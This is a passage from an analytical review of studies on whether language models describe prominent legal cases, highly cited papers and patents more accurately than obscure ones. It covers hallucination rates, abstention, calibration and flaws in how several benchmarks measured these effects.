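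The study reports that abstentions were rare on most other questions but common on requests for quotations. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 abstained on 69 percent of Supreme Court cases and 99.9 percent of lower court cases. It gave false quotations for 31 percent of Supreme Court cases and 0.1 percent of lower court cases, and almost never gave a genuine quotation.

If GPT-4 also abstained more often about obscure Supreme Court cases than about famous ones, its knowledge fell off faster than the PageRank curve shows. The study does not report abstentions by percentile, so this is only a guess.

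### Comparing the courts question by question

Subtracting abstentions as well as false answers gives a fairer picture of what GPT-4 knew. These are its shares of correct answers, again with three examples in the prompt:

| GPT-4, correct answers | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms that a real case exists | 82% | 87% | 95% |
| Names the court | 100% | 51% | 17% |
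| Names the opinion's author | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| Names a case that the opinion cites | 17% | 4% | 7% |
| Says whether the court affirmed or reversed | 55% | 50% | not asked |

Models are much more accurate about Supreme Court cases than lower-court cases when asked for an opinion's author, a case it cites, or its own citation. This is good evidence of a real difference in knowledge, since the format of these questions does not give the answer away. But GPT-4 did slightly better on district courts than on courts of appeals. District courts have the lowest overall average largely because a model naming the court has 94 of them to choose from, and because the team did not ask whether district court decisions affirmed or reversed, a question a model can get right half the time by guessing.

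The first row covers only real cases, so it is weaker evidence against an advantage for prominent courts than it appears. In a test that added invented cases and used prompts without examples, GPT-4 accepted 80 percent of the real Supreme Court cases and rejected all of the invented ones, for an average of 90 percent. The average was 86 percent for the courts of appeals and 88 percent for the district courts, so GPT-4 recognised cases from all three levels about equally well.

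GPT-3.5's average fell from 67 percent to 60 and then to 52, barely better than chance, because it answered yes to nearly every question. The invented cases may also have been too easy to detect. A model might reject a name like *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong* because it sounds wrong, even if the model had no information about which cases exist. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included examples, Llama 2 classified every real case as nonexistent.

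Questions about imaginary dissents produced the same pattern as questions about authors. GPT-4 accepted the false premise for 69 percent of Supreme Court cases and 84 percent of appeals court cases. The higher accuracy on Supreme Court cases therefore holds across several kinds of question, but most litigants, especially those without a lawyer, never reach that court.

The courts of appeals allow a comparison between courts of equal rank. For cases decided after 1981, the four models' average rate of false answers ranged from roughly 68 to 76 percent across these courts. The models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California; the Second, which includes New York; and the Third and First, on the East Coast. They did worse on circuits in the middle of the country. This fits the idea that models describe the decisions of prominent courts more accurately, since lawyers regard the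 Second, Third and Ninth as especially influential.

The models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, even though many lawyers consider it the most influential court of appeals. Dahl and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and do not explain it. One possible explanation is that the court owes its reputation to a few major rulings on federal agencies, while a random sample of its decisions consists mostly of routine ones. The study did not plot errors against PageRank for individual appeals decisions, so the result is stronger evidence against reputation as a predictor of accuracy than against centrality.

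### How confident the models were

Centrality would matter less as a warning if a model were reliably less confident when it was wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are true. OpenAI and Google did not reveal the internal probabilities of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so the team estimated confidence by randomly sampling ten more answers to each question and counting how many matched the model's main answer.

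They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's confidence with its share of answers that were not false. The average gap is the expected calibration error:

$$ECE = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|X - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]|\,\big]$$

Here X is the confidence, and Y is 0 if the answer is false and 1 otherwise. If a model repeats an answer eight times out of ten, and half of such answers are true, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points.

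The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 gave the fewest false answers but was worse calibrated than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so its errors were harder to detect by repeating the question.

The study reports that calibration was poorer for lower courts. This holds for the question of which court decided a case, where the Supreme Court answer is obvious, but GPT-4 shows the reverse on most of the other questions. When it was asked for an opinion's author with examples in the prompt, the gap between how often it repeated its answer and how often it was right was 45 points for the Supreme Court, 36 for the courts of appeals and 32 for the district courts. It named the right justice only 20 percent of the time, which implies that it repeated its answer roughly 65 percent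 of the time and that many of those repeated answers must have been wrong. A lawyer who took consistency as a sign of truth would have been misled most often about the Supreme Court, even though GPT-4 described that court's cases most accurately.

A mathematical correction reduced the average gap to between 3 and 5 points for all four models. For Llama 2, it did this by lowering all confidence scores below 30 percent, which is accurate but not much help in choosing between answers. The correction also requires a set of questions with known answers.

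### Newer models and a much harder task

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, with questions based on 1,000 American court opinions from the past decade. In the hardest task, the model reads a short description of a client's problem, which the researchers derived from one of the opinions. The model must then list the cases that the court cited, without looking anything up or being told which opinion it was.

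The benchmark scores these lists by F1, which penalises both wrong citations and missing ones:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matching citations}}{\text{citations the model lists} + \text{citations in the opinion}}$$

If an opinion cites 15 cases and the model lists five, one of which matches, F1 is 2/20, or 10 on a scale of 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average F1 of 6.80. It scored 6.35 when given some of the opinion's citations and asked for the rest. No model reached 7 on either task.

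The benchmark counted an answer as wrong if it named a real and relevant case that the opinion did not cite. Different precedents can often support the same argument, and even an experienced lawyer would struggle to guess which ones a particular judge had chosen. The low scores therefore don't show that the models had almost no information about the cases. Dahl's questions, which each concern a fact about a named case, are a better test of how accurately a model describes a source.

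The researchers also conclude that models are better at checking citations than at supplying them. Part of that difference comes from the scoring. In a task where models identify the case behind an anonymised story, naming the wrong case earns two points out of five, or 40 out of 100. Of the 21 models, 17 scored between 36 and 44. In another task, a model can earn 40 by claiming that every citation contains an error without ever giving the right correction, and many models scored only slightly higher.

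For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94 percent of low-scoring answers named a specific authority instead of admitting uncertainty. When Chen, Yin and Zhou told three smaller models not to guess, the abstention rate rose from 10 to 30 percent for Qwen3-14B and from zero to 37 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, but hardly changed for Mistral-7B. None of the three gave more correct citations.

The benchmark does not break its results down by prominence, citation count or court level. Adding such a breakdown would be fairly easy, because the benchmark's opinions come from the Caselaw Access Project, which also published the PageRank scores that Dahl and colleagues used. Matching the cited cases to their scores would show whether the models supplied central ones more often. But a model that always listed famous cases would score well on those cases, even if it could not match opinions to the cases they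 cite.

### Can models do more than name popular authorities?

ICJ-Graph, the dataset of International Court of Justice decisions that Wannasiwaporn and colleagues released in November 2026, includes a check for this problem. The Court decides disputes between states and gives legal advice to United Nations bodies. For each of 199 decisions, the model is given the case's name and year, and either the parties and their claims or the legal question put to the Court. It must then predict which of the Court's earlier cases, which legal provisions (mostly treaty articles) and which UN resolutions the decision cites.

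Each baseline is a fixed list of the most-cited authorities. The scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the models had no access to tools:

| | Cases | Provisions | UN resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| muse-spark-1.3 | 0.372 | 0.325 | 0.263 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 0.341 | 0.272 | 0.259 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 0.334 | 0.228 | 0.198 |
| deepseek-v4-flash-0731 | 0.277 | 0.232 | 0.164 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
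| Short list of most-cited authorities | 0.138 | 0.158 | 0.013 |
| Longer list of most-cited authorities | 0.179 | 0.232 | 0.024 |

The short lists contain six cases, five provisions or one resolution, and the longer ones contain 18, 12 or two.

On cases, four of the five models clearly beat both fixed lists, so they did more than recite famous precedents. The best model scored about twice as high as the longer list. The oldest, gpt-5-mini, did no better than a fixed list. On provisions, the longer list matched deepseek-v4-flash-0731 and slightly beat gpt-5.6-luna, so popularity alone could account for scores as high as theirs. Few UN resolutions recur from case to case, so a fixed list is nearly useless for predicting them, and every model beat it easily.

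The lists are probably too weak a baseline for cases because they are the same for every decision, and a judgment from the 1950s cannot cite a precedent from the 1990s. A list of the most-cited authorities available when each case was decided would do better and narrow the models' lead. Many of the decisions may also have been in the models' training data, in which case the models were reproducing memorized citations rather than predicting them. That would make the results a poor test of forecasting but would not stop them from measuring parametric knowledge.

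Tools for searching the Court's records raised every model's average score on all three kinds of citation. The gains on cases were modest. For example, muse-spark-1.3 rose from 0.372 to 0.415, the highest score in the study. Even with access to the records, models failed to predict most of what the Court cited, which suggests that the task depends on judgment at least as much as on memory. The answer key also has some gaps, as the researchers could confirm 234 of the 250 automatically extracted citations they checked.

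Like the American benchmark, ICJ-Graph does not report how accuracy varies with an authority's citation count. The models beat the popularity lists, but we can't tell whether they did so by naming obscure authorities or by choosing more carefully among well-known ones.

### Which cases models choose to cite

In ordinary use, a model often chooses which cases to cite, so it can leave out those it has the least information about. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 cited mostly landmark cases, and the median case had been cited over 500 times. For one version of GPT-4o, the median was 105.

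GPT-3.5 nevertheless made far more mistakes. About 25 percent of its citations referred to no real case or paired a case's name with another case's citation, against 1.23 percent for the best version of GPT-4o and 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. A model that cites less famous cases can evidently be more reliable than one that cites landmark cases. But this comparison between models does not show whether each model made more errors on its more obscure citations. A comparison within each model would have to leave out invented cases, because they have no citation count.

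Another graph in the same study shows that cases with and without citation errors had similar citation counts. The researchers inserted most of those errors themselves to test error-detection systems, so the similarity reflects how they built the dataset and is not evidence against a prominence effect.

### Has anyone repeated the PageRank test?

No published study seems to have repeated the original tests on models from 2025 or 2026, and recent work still relies on their results. The review *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) restates the finding about prominence, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives "at least 58%" as the hallucination rate of general-purpose models.

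That rate comes from a version of GPT-4 released in November 2023 and should not be applied to current models. *NitiBench+* (2026) found, for example, that the best current models almost never invent sections of Thai statutes. The slope of the PageRank curve for newer models is harder to guess. They may now describe obscure Supreme Court decisions as accurately as famous ones, or they may have learned most of the Supreme Court's work but still be unreliable about the district courts, for which nobody has plotted this curve.

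A new test could also produce a false pattern if it used a citation network to decide which sources exist. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, asked four models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked whether the statute articles they cited appeared in a network built from court decisions. When the network covered about 33,000 decisions, 15 to 21 percent of the citations appeared to be invented, but only 0.1 to 1.1 percent of citations in the same answers did when it covered 58 million. All 54 articles missing from the smaller network were real.

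An article that courts rarely cite is more likely to be missing from a small network. A researcher who checked models' citations against that network would count many correct citations of obscure articles as errors. Accuracy would then appear to rise with centrality even if the models were equally accurate for every article. Dahl and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their questions by asking the models for facts about real decisions.

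## Does a paper's citation count predict how accurately models describe it?

Language models are far better at naming a paper's authors when the paper is highly cited than when it is rarely cited. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote each one. All three models had error rates above 98 percent on papers with at most two citations, and between 17 and 36 percent on papers with more than 4,096.

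Most other researchers ask a model to suggest references on a topic and then check whether the references are real. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but it lets the model decide which papers get checked. The results show well which papers models tend to name, but they are a poor guide to how accuracy changes with citation count.

### Papers drawn at random

Zhong and colleagues began with about 10 million random records from the Open Academic Graph, a public index of academic literature. They kept the 1.92 million English-language journal and conference papers whose details matched a second database. Half of these had seven citations or fewer, so a simple random sample would have contained almost no highly cited papers. The team therefore divided the papers into 13 bands by citation count (0 to 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 8 and so on, up to more than 4,096) and randomly drew up to 100 papers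 from each band in each of eight fields.

Most papers have several authors, so the error rate gives partial credit:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{H + U}{M + H + U}$$

M is the number of names that appear both in the real author list and in the model's answer, H is the number that only the model gave, and U is the number of real authors it left out. If Ahmed, Brown and Costa wrote a paper and the model answers "Ahmed and Diaz", then M is 1, H is 1 and U is 2, so the error rate is 3/4, or 75 percent.

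Error rates fell steadily with each higher citation band. Citation count and error rate were negatively correlated for every model in every field, with rank correlations ranging from −0.23 for GPT-4o on materials science to −0.55 for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on computer science. These correlations are moderate, so many papers depart from the trend. The lowest error rates also apply to very few papers, since only 178 of the 1.92 million had more than 4,096 citations.

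After the team adjusted for publication year, field, number of authors and title length, each doubling of the citation count still cut the odds of an error by about 35 percent. For example, if the error rate is 98 percent at one citation (odds of 49 to 1), twelve doublings, to 4,096 citations, reduce the odds to about 0.28 to 1, an error rate of 22 percent. The models' error rate on the most-cited papers was close to this, so a steady decline fits the results at both ends of the scale without a threshold in between.

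Zhong and colleagues also checked whether highly cited papers appear more often in training text. They searched two open training collections for 6,048 papers, counting how often each title occurred together with the first author's name. Papers with fewer than five citations hardly ever turned up, and the average count rose unevenly with citations. The search was sensitive to small differences in capitalisation and punctuation, so it must have missed many mentions. The three tested models' training data is also private and may differ from these collections. Even so, the counts are direct evidence of a link between a paper's citations and how often it appears in training text.

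The prompt required a list of names and gave the models no way to decline. The 98 percent figure therefore measures how little they could recall, not how often a chatbot would volunteer false authors if it could say that it didn't know. On papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong.

GPT-4o did much better when it only had to recognise a paper's authors. Zhong and colleagues showed it the real author list alongside three others of the same length from the same field. After a correction for guessing, it scored 79 percent even on papers with at most two citations. They conclude that the model mostly stores the information but fails to retrieve it, much as Calderon and colleagues found for facts on Wikipedia.

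A model can also pass this test without having stored anything about the paper. If it associates a certain chemist with zeolites, it can pick that chemist's team for a paper on zeolites. In a harder version, the researchers created a wrong answer by substituting a real collaborator of the first author. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped but stayed far above chance. The drop suggests that some of the original score came from such associations. It would also be odd for a model to have stored author lists for so many papers that barely appear in open training collections.

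The researchers also examined the internal activity of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, just before each began its answer. A simple regression on this activity alone explained about 60 percent of the variation in the logarithm of citation count, compared with 13 percent for the text of the title. When the researchers suppressed this signal, the model made more errors on papers it had otherwise described correctly. Suppressing random signals of the same strength had a smaller effect. These results show that the signal, whatever it represents, is not just a by-product of how famous papers phrase their titles.

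### When the model chooses the papers

An invented example shows what goes wrong when researchers check only the references a model suggests. Suppose a model can correctly describe 80 percent of the famous papers in a field and 5 percent of the obscure ones. A researcher who tests the model on randomly chosen papers will find roughly those figures. But when the researcher asks the model for references instead, it lists 40 famous papers, 36 of them correctly, and 10 obscure papers, 8 of them correctly. It also makes up 10 papers.

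| Share correct | Famous papers | Obscure papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher draws papers at random | 80% | 5% | 75 points |
| Model chooses, ignoring invented papers | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Model chooses, counting invented papers as obscure | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

The model did well on the ten obscure papers because it listed ones it could recall and left out the hundreds it had no information about. Ignoring the invented papers therefore hides most of the real gap in accuracy between obscure and highly cited papers.

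Counting invented papers as obscure brings back the accuracy gap between obscure and famous papers, but the gap is an artifact of the grouping. Invented papers have no citations, so they all fall into the obscure group. That group would then look worse even if the model described real obscure papers as accurately as famous ones.

### One hundred references from GPT-4.1

This problem affects the best-known result on citation counts. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up all 100 references on Google Scholar. Fifteen references were fully correct and scored 2, 68 were real papers with some wrong details and scored 1, and 17 were invented and scored 0.

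Niimi then split the references at the median citation count, 818. The average score was 1.245 in the high group and 0.725 in the low group. But Niimi doesn't say whether the comparison included the 17 invented papers or, if it did, what citation count they were given.

The 100 references scored 98 points (15 × 2 + 68). A high group of 49 references with 61 points averages 1.245, and a low group of 51 with 37 points averages 0.725. Together, these groups account for all 100 references and all 98 points.

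The obvious choice is to give an invented paper zero citations, which would put all 17 in the low group. If Niimi did so, the comparison looks like this without them:

| | High group | Low group |
|---|---|---|
| Real papers | 49 | 34 |
| Fully correct | 12 (24%) | 3 (9%) |
| Average score, real papers only | 1.24 | 1.09 |

The gap in average score falls from 0.52 to 0.16, so the treatment of invented papers would account for about 70 percent of it. The remaining gap is in the expected direction, but it is based on 15 correct references and could plausibly be chance. Niimi may also have used a different rule.

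Another of Niimi's results avoids this trap because it uses only real papers. Among 81 of them, the logarithm of the citation count had a correlation of 0.75 with fidelity, meaning how closely GPT-4.1's version matched the true reference. Niimi measured fidelity with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with 1 for an essentially perfect match. On average, a paper with ten times as many citations scored about 0.2 higher. (Niimi counted 83 real papers, so two are missing, possibly because they had no citations.)

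The correlation is strong, but it depends on which references Niimi could trace to a real paper. GPT-4.1 listed a paper called *Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives*. Niimi matched it to a 2020 article by the same authors, *Generative adversarial networks*, which has 19,612 citations, and scored the reference as a real paper with errors. An equally garbled reference to an obscure paper would be much harder to recognise, and a checker might well score it as an invention. The 81 papers could therefore leave out some of the model's worst attempts at obscure ones, in which case the true relationship may be even stronger than the correlation suggests.

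### Thresholds and the order in which details become reliable

Niimi extended the analysis in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) and identified two thresholds. GPT-4.1 supposedly begins to shift from fabricating a paper's reference to recalling it when the paper has about 90 citations, and reproduces the reference almost word for word beyond about 1,200.

The lower threshold is the point where a fitted S-shaped curve passes halfway between the worst and best fidelity scores in the sample. It depends on the worst score, so adding another hundred references could easily move it.

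The upper threshold, 1,248, is the citation count of the least-cited paper that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly. The model still made errors on papers above it. Niimi's examples include references with wrong co-authors or journals for papers with 2,613, 3,143 and 12,218 citations. Only 15 references were fully correct, so at least 34 of the 49 in the high group contained an error. Someone who didn't check references to papers with more than 1,200 citations would miss many mistakes.

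Some details became reliable at lower citation counts than others. Among the 68 real papers with errors, titles and first authors were right more often as citations increased, starting from fairly low counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. This makes sense if accuracy depends on repetition, because people who discuss a paper usually mention its title and first author, while page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists.

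The accuracy of the publication year did not correlate with citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from when research on the topic was most active. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 in the year field. In all four faulty references that Niimi compares with the real ones, the model gave the year as 2023, although the papers date from 2020 to 2022. Niimi's analysis of individual details also left out the 15 fully correct references, all of which had the right year.

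### Larger topics and larger models

Smith and colleagues ran a much bigger test of suggested references, asking 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from broad subjects such as education to narrow ones such as school dropout prevention in rural areas. The models produced 8,913 references, and an automated service called SourceVerify compared each one with academic databases.

Each reference's quality score is its authenticity multiplied by its relevance. Authenticity measures how well the title, authors, year, venue and identifier match a real record, and contradictions lower it. Relevance is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether another model judged that the paper fits the topic. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half of the references are real.

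Smith and colleagues explain their results in terms of signal and noise. A model has to store many more facts than it has separate directions in its internal representations, so the facts overlap. When the model retrieves one fact, the others add noise. A larger model has more room, which reduces the noise, and a fact that appears more often in training text leaves a stronger signal. The model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the noise. They present this account as a motivation for their formula and do not claim to derive it from the account.

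The formula fits an S-shaped curve to results from 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19$$

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The paper does not state the unit for P, but the formula makes sense only in billions, because with the full number of parameters the formula would predict nearly perfect references from even the smallest model.

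Take a model with 8 billion parameters and climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works. The logarithms are 0.90 and 6.08, so

$$z = 1.48 \times 0.90 + 0.46 \times 6.08 - 5.19 \approx -1.06$$

and the predicted quality is 0.26. The same calculation gives the other values here:

| Predicted quality | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
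|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Model size matters more than topic size in this formula. Making a model ten times larger raises z by 1.48, as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic.

The formula explains 60 percent of the variation in quality (R-squared 0.599). Model size accounts for 42 points and topic size for the other 18. Individual models can be far from the curve. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had an average quality of 0.32, while the Qwen3 version of the same size had only 0.05.

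S counts the works on a topic, not the citations to a particular paper, so the 0.46 doesn't measure the effect of citations. A topic with a million works includes many papers that nobody cites, and the formula doesn't predict whether a model can describe them.

Models choose which papers to cite, which may also exaggerate the effect of topic size. A model asked for ten references on climate change can pick the ten most famous of 1.2 million papers. On rural school dropout prevention, it has to find ten among 32, or list papers on school dropout in general and lose points for relevance. It could therefore score worse on the narrow topic even if it recalled papers with the same number of citations equally well, whatever their topic.

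Smith and colleagues also checked how often other works cite each reference that SourceVerify had confirmed as real. The median was 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 806 for the basic version with 405 billion parameters, and 589 for a version with further training. Across ten models from four families, the median fell by a little more than half for every tenfold increase in model size.

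We would expect this if models learn the most-cited papers first and larger models also learn less-cited ones. But the medians describe only the references that models got right, so they don't give an error rate for papers with 800 citations or for papers with 80. A larger model might also cite less famous papers more often for some other reason, such as having more of them to choose from.

Co-author Matthew Smith co-founded SourceVerify, the service that graded the references, and has a financial interest in it. The team disclosed this, published the checked references for the open models, and left Smith's own ratings out of the service's accuracy figures. In 301 comparisons with human judgements, SourceVerify never passed a fake reference as real. It failed to confirm 17 references to real papers, and each of those references contained a mistake. If databases cover obscure papers less well,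 such failures would make models look slightly worse on narrow topics than they really are.

### A weaker result from medicine

*Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots* (Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues, 2026) reports in its abstract that topics with higher citation counts had lower error rates, but its detailed results offer little support for this. The researchers picked 25 papers on clinical guidelines for ear, nose and throat conditions. On three consecutive days, they asked three configurations of ChatGPT and three of Gemini for references on each paper's subject. They found a significant link between the paper's citation count and the share of errors for only one of the six chatbots, ChatGPT-4.0, the oldest version of ChatGPT tested.

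One positive result out of six is weak evidence of a link, though a link would have been hard to detect with this test. Every guideline paper had at least 100 citations, so there were no obscure topics to compare. The researchers also used the citation count of the guideline paper behind each question, but most of the references the chatbots returned were to other papers. As in the study by Smith and colleagues, the citation count describes the topic rather than the source that the model got right or wrong.

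### Models name famous papers more often than human authors do

Suggested references show which papers a model tends to name, though they are a poor test of accuracy. Algaba and colleagues removed the citations from 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to fill the gaps. According to the summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 64 to 68 percent of the suggestions were real papers, with a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers the human authors had cited.

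Algaba and colleagues later collected 274,000 references from GPT-4o for 10,000 papers in many fields. Between 40 and 50 percent of the references existed, and about 90 percent of those were among the 10 percent most cited in their field.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed models' bias towards popular papers in *Citing Less Critically*. They hid more than 132,000 citations in 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write replacements. The models cited popular papers more than the human authors had, especially when drawing a contrast. Human authors more often used recent, specialised work for that purpose.

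Liu, Chen and colleagues found that models also favour older papers, whereas *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that Algaba and colleagues found a preference for more recent ones. The tests used different models and different papers, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The preference for famous papers may weaken as models grow. *Galactica* (2022), which introduced an early language model for science, found that larger versions of the model came closer to the real distribution of citations.

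These findings are consistent with better memory for famous papers, but they could also occur without it. A model could be able to describe an obscure paper accurately and still recommend the famous one, as many lecturers would.

### Do models that name famous papers make fewer of them up?

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI from ten models. A program searched three databases for each reference and counted it as a fabrication if it found no close match. Fabrication rates ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

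The strict matching rule probably inflated the higher figures. Under a looser rule, the range was 9.3 to 23.8 percent. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references that only the looser rule accepted, and it classified 71 as real. Many of the supposed fabrications were therefore real papers with mistakes in the title, authors or year.

The rates also seem to mix different tasks. Under the strict rule, 55 percent of references were fabricated when the prompt asked for seminal papers, and 74 percent when it asked for recent ones. The rate for all 69,557 references was 42 percent, which is lower than both, so the total must include other prompts, presumably those that gave the models a list of real papers to choose from. If so, a plain request for references would produce more fabrications than the figures for each model suggest.

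The confirmed references were mostly to well-known papers. Their median citation count ranged from 359 to about 1,130 across models, compared with a median between 50 and 100 for all papers in these fields. The two GPT-5 models had the highest medians and, under the strict rule, the lowest fabrication rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 named the least-cited papers and had two of the five highest fabrication rates.

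This comparison is between models, so it doesn't establish a prominence effect. The GPT-5 models also gave much shorter lists. GPT-5-mini supplied 3,149 confirmed references, while DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied 6,023 and had a fabrication rate of 28.9 percent. A model can lower its fabrication rate by citing only a few famous papers, even if it knows no more about obscure ones. The pattern was reversed in the legal drafting test described earlier, where GPT-3.5 cited the most famous cases and made far more mistakes than later versions of ChatGPT.

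### Details other than the authors

Zhong and colleagues' experiment covers only author names. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested a wider range of details and chose the papers themselves. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for complete references. The models could search the web, so the results don't measure parametric knowledge alone.

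| Details correct | Highly cited papers | Little-cited papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Page numbers | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| All details | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

Accuracy was lower for little-cited papers on every detail, and page numbers suffered more than the year or venue. (The scores for titles and authors are less informative, because the question already contained the title and the first author's name.)

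Most of the newest papers (last column) had no citations. Their citation counts were similar to those of the little-cited group, but the models did 17 points worse overall on the newest papers. Few of these papers could have been in the training data, and search engines had little time to index them. A model is therefore more likely to misdescribe a paper from last month than one from 2016, even if each has one citation.

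Citation count may not matter for tasks that require no memory of the paper. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) tested how well eight models classify why one paper cites another, for example to give background or to use a method. The correlation between citation count and accuracy was −0.02 on one dataset and 0.04 on the other. The researchers conclude that the models were matching surface patterns in the text they received rather than recalling the cited work.

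None of these experiments tested how accurately models describe a paper's findings, which matter more to most readers than who wrote it. If citations mainly help models learn the details that citations repeat, accuracy about findings may rise more slowly with citation count than accuracy about authors. Researchers could test this by drawing papers at random, as Zhong and colleagues did, and asking models what each one measured and concluded.

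## Does the pattern hold for patents?

No published study appears to have tested whether language models state facts more accurately about highly cited patents than about rarely cited ones. Any answer has to be inferred from how patents cite one another, how much patent text models are trained on, and how well models do on other patent tasks. Closed-book accuracy probably rises with a patent's citation count, but less steeply than for scientific papers, because many citations to a patent come with no discussion of it.

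### How patents come to cite one another

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time. Its claims are numbered sentences that define what it covers. An invention must be new to qualify, so an examiner at the patent office compares the claims with the prior art, which includes earlier patents, papers and products. Most citations between patents come from this comparison, and they don't imply that anyone admired or built on the earlier invention.

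In the United States, applicants supply many of the citations. Their duty of candour requires them to disclose all the material prior art they know about. Breaking this duty can make a patent unenforceable, so citing too much is safer than citing too little. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (Rose, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes one earlier study that found examiners generally don't use applicants' references. It also describes another that argued companies cite especially many references after someone challenges their patents in court. At the European Patent Office, only examiners add references to other patents, and they label each one by its relevance.

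Rose and colleagues also ran their own test on 15.9 million citations from patents to scientific papers. They used a language model to find the 1,000 papers most similar to each patent. Only 13 percent of the cited papers were among them, though this is a strict standard with many millions of papers to choose from. After adjustments for field and year, papers cited in US patents were 7 percentage points less likely to be in the top 1,000 than papers cited in European ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the duty of candour. But the gap was 6 points for Canada, which they don't list as having such a duty, and only 3 for Israel, which they do. The duty may explain only part of the difference, and citations from one patent to another could follow a different pattern.

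A patent can collect many citations without anyone writing about it. The front page of a US patent lists earlier patents by number, date and inventor, with no explanation of what they do or why they matter. If a company attaches the same long list to a hundred applications, every patent on the list could gain a hundred citations. Courts, by comparison, usually say something about the precedents they cite.

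Examiners do discuss some of the references. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*PatRe*, 2026) collected the examination records of 480 recent US patents and found an average of 8.6 cited references and 6.3 discussed ones. The ratio of discussed to cited references was 42 percent in mechanical engineering and 98 percent in physics. In chemistry it was 200 percent, so the two counts evidently don't cover the same set of references. The discussion takes place in letters between the examiner and the applicant, and it is unclear how many of these reach training data.

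### Plenty of patent text, but little about each patent

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues audited C4, the web corpus from the deletion experiment described earlier. They were surprised to find that Google's patent site contributed more text than any other website, and that a second patent site was in the top ten. But the text from Google's site came from only about 90,700 patents, 70,489 of them American. The US patent office has received about 20 million applications, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), so C4 contained Google's page for roughly one in 280 of them.

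More recent collections cover far more patents. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed text. US patent documents were the second-largest source, with millions of patents and applications going back to 1782. *SciTBERT* (2026) introduced models trained on the text of all the US patent applications in a public database as of April 2026.

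Even complete coverage may give a model only a few chances to learn the details of a particular patent. The Common Pile team removed near-duplicates, meaning documents sharing more than 90 percent of their 20-word sequences. A published application and the resulting patent can be that similar, in which case only one would remain. When the team trained a model on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), it aimed to repeat each source no more than six times. A detail found in only one patent would then appear about six times at most. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, even 100 appearances were too few for a model to use its full capacity.

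Stock phrases such as "in one embodiment" appear in millions of patents. A model can therefore learn to write convincing patent prose without learning who owns a given patent or what its third claim covers.

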